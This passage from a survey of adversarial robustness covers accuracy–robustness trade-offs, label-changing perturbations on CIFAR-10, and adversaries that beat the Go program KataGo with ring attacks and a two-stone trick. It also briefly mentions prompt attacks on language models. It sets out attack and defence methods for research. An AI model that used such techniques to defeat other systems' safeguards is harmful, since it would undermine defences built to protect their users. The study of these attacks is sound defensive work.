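In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a task in which no learner can be both accurate and robust, even with unlimited examples, so a lack of data is not the only obstacle. Each input in the task has one value that strongly predicts the label but has the wrong sign 5% of the time, and many values that each predict it weakly. Tramèr and Boneh later kept this structure when they adapted the task for their proof about different norms.

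Suppose the 10,000 weak values now average +0.03 for class A and −0.03 for class B, with the same noise as before. Adding them up gives the right class 99.9% of the time. An attacker allowed to move every value by 0.06 can make the weak values of class A look exactly like those of class B but can hardly change the strong value.

Now take 1,000 unaltered inputs from class B. In 50 of them, the strong value wrongly points to A. A classifier with 99% accuracy can get only ten of the 1,000 wrong, so it must answer B for at least 40 of those 50. Next, take 1,000 inputs from class A and let the attacker alter the weak values. In 950 of them, the strong value points to A and the weak values point to B, just as in the 50 inputs from class B. The classifier cannot tell the two groups apart, so it answers B for at least four-fifths of the 950 as well. That leaves at most 190 correct answers, or 19%.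 (In the other 50, everything now points to B. Getting any of those right would cost the classifier more errors on ordinary inputs.)

The same counting gives a limit for any level of clean accuracy:

| Clean accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 97% | 57% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 99% | 19% |

A classifier that uses only the strong value gets 95% in both columns. A classifier can do better on ordinary inputs only by using the weak values, which the attacker controls. More data would not help, because this trade-off holds even for a classifier that knows the task perfectly.

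Photographs probably don't force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured how far apart images of different classes are. In CIFAR-10, even the closest pair differs by about 0.21 in at least one colour value, nearly seven times the usual attack budget of 0.031. Allowed changes therefore can't make images from two classes identical, and some function could classify all of these images correctly under every allowed change. Training may still fail to find that function. But adding photographs or synthetic images to the training data has raised clean and robust accuracy together, which would be surprising if current models were already at a fixed limit.

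Other researchers attribute the conflict between accuracy and robustness to how robustness is defined. Standard robust accuracy requires a model to give the same answer everywhere within the attack budget. In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022), Pang, Lin and colleagues argue that this forces models to be too smooth. They propose that a model's probabilities should change wherever the true class probabilities change. Under that definition, a model that matched the true probabilities everywhere would have no standard or robust error, so accuracy and robustness could not conflict.

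*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* attributes part of the conflict to a network's last layer, which usually scores each class by taking the dot product of the image's features and a reference vector for that class. In a ResNet-50, the features are on average at 67 degrees to the correct class's vector and 90 degrees to the others. Near 90 degrees the score is close to zero, so a small change in the features changes it by a large proportion. This sensitivity helps the network separate similar classes, but it also helps an attacker. A classifier that measures the distance to each vector is less sensitive, and on CIFAR-10 an ordinarily trained network with such a layer kept high accuracy under Auto-PGD at small perturbation budgets. Models that turned out to have masked gradients also typically resisted gradient attacks without adversarial training, so this one result is weak evidence.

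### When an allowed change alters what people see

Both arguments so far assume that the attacker's allowed changes never alter an image's correct label. If an allowed change makes a picture of a horse look like a dog, a model that still answers "horse" is scored as correct even though it is wrong.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues changed MNIST digits so that people read a different digit but the model's answer stayed the same. Some of the models they fooled came with a correct mathematical proof that no change within the perturbation budget could alter their answer. When such a change turned one digit into another, the proof therefore guaranteed a wrong answer. Training for a larger budget made models more prone to this error because they learned to ignore changes that matter to people.

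The MNIST budget is very large, whereas changes of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 are supposed to be harmless. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this assumption about CIFAR-10 on the 2,629 test images that their best model misclassified under AutoAttack, including 632 that it misclassified even without an attack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 each classified the attacked images and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people then did the same for the original images.

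The four participants' accuracy was on average 25% lower on the attacked images, and at least 21% lower for each person. The researchers counted an image as valid if two of the four chose the original label, or one chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were not. For 39% of the invalid images, most participants chose the same wrong class as the model. In the rest, they could not make out any clear object.

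To estimate a human score for the whole test, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would correctly classify all 7,371 images that the model got right.

| Images counted | Best model | People, estimated |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 73.71% | 90.46% |
| 9,273, without the invalid ones | 79.49% | 96.46% |

On this estimate, a model that matched human perception exactly would score about 90%, and the benchmark would count many of its sensible answers as errors. That score is close to the ceiling from the scaling curves, and Bartoldson and colleagues take the agreement as support for both figures. Both are uncertain, though, so the match may be partly luck. The study had few participants, and they knew the research. They also misclassified some of the original photographs, which are only 32 pixels wide, so the attack does not account for all of the missing ten points.

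The 90% figure is also not a proven maximum. An attacked image can look like a dog to people and still be numerically much closer to the original horse image than to any real photograph of a dog. A model could learn to use that similarity to recover the original label, though it would then disagree with human viewers.

The invalid images account for only 28% of the model's errors. At least one viewer could still recognise each of the other 1,902 misclassified images, and leaving out the invalid ones raises the model's score by less than six points. But the problem may grow as models improve. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work which found that attacks computed on robust networks are more likely to fool people, perhaps because the attacker has to change something meaningful. Their own preliminary tests also found invalid images among those generated during training, so the model is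 sometimes trained to give a label that no longer fits the image.

### Attacks that the training never sampled

Training can teach a model to resist only the attacks it includes and others that the model processes similarly enough. The earlier results on other norms and on rephrased prompts fit this explanation, but people can disagree about which changes to an image or text should count as attacks. The board game Go leaves less room for such disagreement because it has fixed rules and a clear winner.

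In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it. KataGo, whose networks anyone can download, was the strongest open-source Go program when the experiments began. It learned mostly by playing against itself. It searches ahead before each move, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches. With 64 visits it already plays better than any human.

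In 2022, researchers trained an adversary, a program trained only to beat the Go program KataGo. It led KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then captured the whole ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late. The adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, although amateurs could beat the adversary.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, consider Go a favourable test for defences because the program's average play is far better than a person's, the attacker can make only legal moves, and playing safely against a trick need not conflict with playing well. Their attackers could query the defender's network but had no access to its weights or gradients. Go has no perturbation budget, so they proposed other measures of robustness, including whether the program makes losing mistakes that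 a person would avoid and how much computation an attacker needs to train a winning adversary.

#### Training on prepared positions

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded first. According to the project website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, in December 2022 he began running about 0.1% of KataGo's practice games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. Wu and other players wrote these positions by hand, so KataGo trained on prepared examples, not on attacks recomputed against its network. He later added more positions as players found new versions of the attack.

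The retrained networks beat the original adversary. But when researchers trained that adversary further against a network from May 2023, it won 47% of games. Tseng and colleagues then attacked two later networks, from December 2023 and May 2024, and won most games against both at 4,096 visits.

One of their adversaries used a different trick, leading KataGo to give away two stones for no reason in a line of play that depended on taking one back. A rule against repeating an earlier position forbade the recapture, and a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed lost survived. KataGo had trained under that rule, and one of its inputs marks the moves the rule forbids.

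#### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues developed the second defence themselves, and it is much closer to adversarial training. They started with the undefended 2022 network and had it play 18% of its training games against the current adversary and the rest against itself. When the network stopped improving, they trained the adversary further against it, and they repeated this for nine rounds.

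After each round of training, the network won over 95% of games at 256 visits against the adversary it had just faced, and it kept beating earlier ones. It rarely won every game, even though the adversary's strategy was crude. The final adversary still beat the final network in 59% of games at 4,096 visits. Another adversary, which had no access to the intermediate networks and was trained with only 5% as much computation as the defender, won 81% of games at 512 visits but 4% at 4,096.

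#### A different architecture

Wu's networks are convolutional, so they combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board, which could explain why they misjudge a large ring. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a vision transformer from scratch by self-play and brought it to about the level of top human players. The original adversary, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of games against it, and 78% after further training.

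The table shows the main results. The last column gives the computation used to produce each adversary as a share of the defender's computation. The adversary's figure includes any earlier version it started from.

| Defender | Adversary | Defender's visits | Adversary's wins | Share of computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, June 2022 | original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Prepared positions, May 2023 | new ring attack | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
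| Prepared positions, December 2023 | two-stone trick | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| | new ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| | same | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Prepared positions, May 2024 | new ring attack | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| | same | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | final adversary | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| | same | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| | separate adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | new ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

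The 467% figure is so high because the transformer's own training was short and the figure includes training the original adversary. The extra training against the transformer took about 410 GPU-days, less than the 563 spent training the transformer itself.

The extra training for the attack on the May 2024 network took only about 290 GPU-days, while the defender had used more than 41,000. An attacker who already has one successful adversary can therefore adapt it with relatively little compute. These wins are consistent with Wu's announcement, which said only that KataGo "should be partially resistant", but they show how limited that resistance was.

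The new ring attacks differ in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. A person would recognize them all as the same trick and counter them the same way, by capturing the small group inside before the ring is captured. An amateur can do this almost every time. The networks trained on many examples, but what they learned did not carry over reliably from one version of the attack to the next.

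The nine-round defence also made the program weaker at ordinary play, although accuracy and robustness need not conflict in Go. The undefended 2022 network beat the defended one in 66% of games when both used the same amount of search.

#### Later results

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself has little reason to explore such positions, but they do not rule out that another architecture would help. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, alternated convolutional and transformer layers in one network. They trained it and a purely convolutional network on a million games between strong human players. On 24 games from the original adversary, the mixed network reduced the probability of a successful attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. This is a large improvement without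 adversarial training, but the games came from an adversary trained against KataGo. An adversary trained against the mixed network might do much better, as happened with the transformer.

Shin Jinseo's 2026 victory over KataGo tells us little about adversarial robustness. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* reported that Shin, the top-ranked player, beat the program on 21 July. He won two games out of three with a two-stone head start, worth about 18 points, against a KataGo with some features turned down. In *go lives*, Lantz interviewed the Go teacher Nate Morse, who credits Shin's accurate reading and, in one game, a long opening sequence he had memorised. A member of Tseng's team, by contrast, had already reproduced several of the adversaries' attacks by hand. Morse also mentions that players still collect positions that KataGo misjudges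 so that its developers can train on them.

### Patching or progress

Some researchers conclude from results like these that adversarial training only patches known failures. Each defended Go network beat the adversaries it was trained against but lost to new ones, which often used another version of the same trick. Language models trained on altered embeddings resisted attacks found by gradient search but not prompts generated by a diffusion model. These researchers think the model never learns the general rule that a person would draw from the examples. More training would then remove more failures, but attacks would still succeed because an attacker needs to find only one case that the training missed.

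Others see partial, measurable protection that has grown over time. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen from 44% to about 75%, and stronger attacks have since lowered the leading models' scores by only fractions of a point. The models were not trained on those attacks, so within the stated perturbation budget they have learned more than defenses against particular attacks. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation. In their nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defender, so faster ways to find varied attacks might allow much broader training. They think a large enough collection of attacks could in principle make a Go program fully robust.

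If training only patches known attacks, the next successful attack should take little computation however many attacks the developers add, whereas it should take more and more if protection is growing. In Go, the ring attacks on Wu's networks took 10% of the defender's computation before the defence and between 9% and 13% after it, which favours the first reading. Against the nine-round network, the adversaries that used little computation failed once the defender searched further, and the one that still won took 26% of the defender's computation, which gives some support to the second. For language models, according to work cited by Zimmerli and colleagues, extra computation currently helps attackers more than defenders when the model's size is fixed, but larger models gain more from defensive training.
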